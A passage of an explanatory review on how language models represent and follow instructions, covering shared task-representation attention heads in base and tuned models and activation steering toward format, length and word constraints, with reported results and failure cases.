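The vectors worked much better in tuned models, but those from tuned models could also steer base models. This suggests that tuning works at least partly by improving the representation itself, and that a base model's later layers can act on such a representation without being tuned.

Davidson and colleagues repeated the procedure with worked examples instead of instructions. Only 7 of the 20 most important attention heads were the same for both in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and only 4 of 20 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Following an instruction therefore doesn't simply reuse the mechanism that base models already have for few-shot prompting.

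*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found still more overlap between base and tuned models. The attention heads that represent the task were largely the same in both, though base models had fewer of them for most tasks. Copying in these heads' average output from successful prompts corrected some of the failures caused by a prompt's wording, and the effect was about as large in base models. On this evidence, tuning may mostly make an existing mechanism more reliable.

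### Steering a model toward a constraint

Short tasks test whether a model recognizes what to do. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, studied constraints on longer answers. They ran a model on pairs of requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", with and without a demand for JSON format, and averaged the difference in activations at the prompt's last token. Scaled to length 1, this difference gives a direction $u$. While the model writes, they change the activations $x$ at one layer to

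$$\tilde{x} = x + (\bar{z} - x^\top u)\,u$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average value of $x^\top u$ on prompts that contain the instruction. The change sets the activations' component along $u$ to that average and leaves the rest alone.

When the prompt didn't mention IFEval's format constraints, four small tuned models met about 10% of them by chance. Steering raised this to about 30%, while writing the constraint in the prompt raised it to between 60% and 90%, so a single direction captures only part of the information in the written constraint. Adding steering to the written constraint clearly helped two of the four models.

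To control length, the researchers used a direction for brevity. As they increased its strength from 0 to 40, one movie plot shrank from 324 words to 23. Steering also helped models stay within a stated number of sentences, but it did this by making answers shorter in general, so it doesn't explain how a model keeps track of a limit.

Adding the direction for "do not use this word" made the forbidden word more likely, apparently because the direction mainly represented the word itself. Subtracting the direction for "use this word" made the word less likely. Steering also failed when the prompt required a particular closing sentence, because averaging over many prompts removes the wording of each one. In a few cases the steered model repeated itself or wrote nonsense.

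Directions from tuned Gemma 2 models also made their base versions better at meeting format constraints. For the 2-billion-parameter model, they worked better than the base model's own directions, which again suggests that tuning improves the representation and that the base model can already use it.

### Open-ended requests

None of these experiments explains why a base model continues "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" with another request. Bigoulaeva and colleagues chose tasks with one-word answers and a clear boundary between instruction and query. Most of their models, including base models, gave a suitable type of answer more than half the time. The method measures the rank of a right answer, so it doesn't suit a recipe request, where many openings would be good.

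Hewitt and colleagues had found that base models already rank a fitting answer above an unrelated one, so the missing step may be a general shift toward answering. Patching could test this by copying a tuned model's activations at the start of its answer into the base model and checking whether the base model then writes a recipe. Even if that worked, it would explain only how the answer begins. A long answer may also have to satisfy several constraints at once. Stolfo and colleagues had some success steering models toward two constraints together, but this doesn't show how a model balances them on its own. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also didn't examine models after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the stage in which developers now train most directly for exact constraints.
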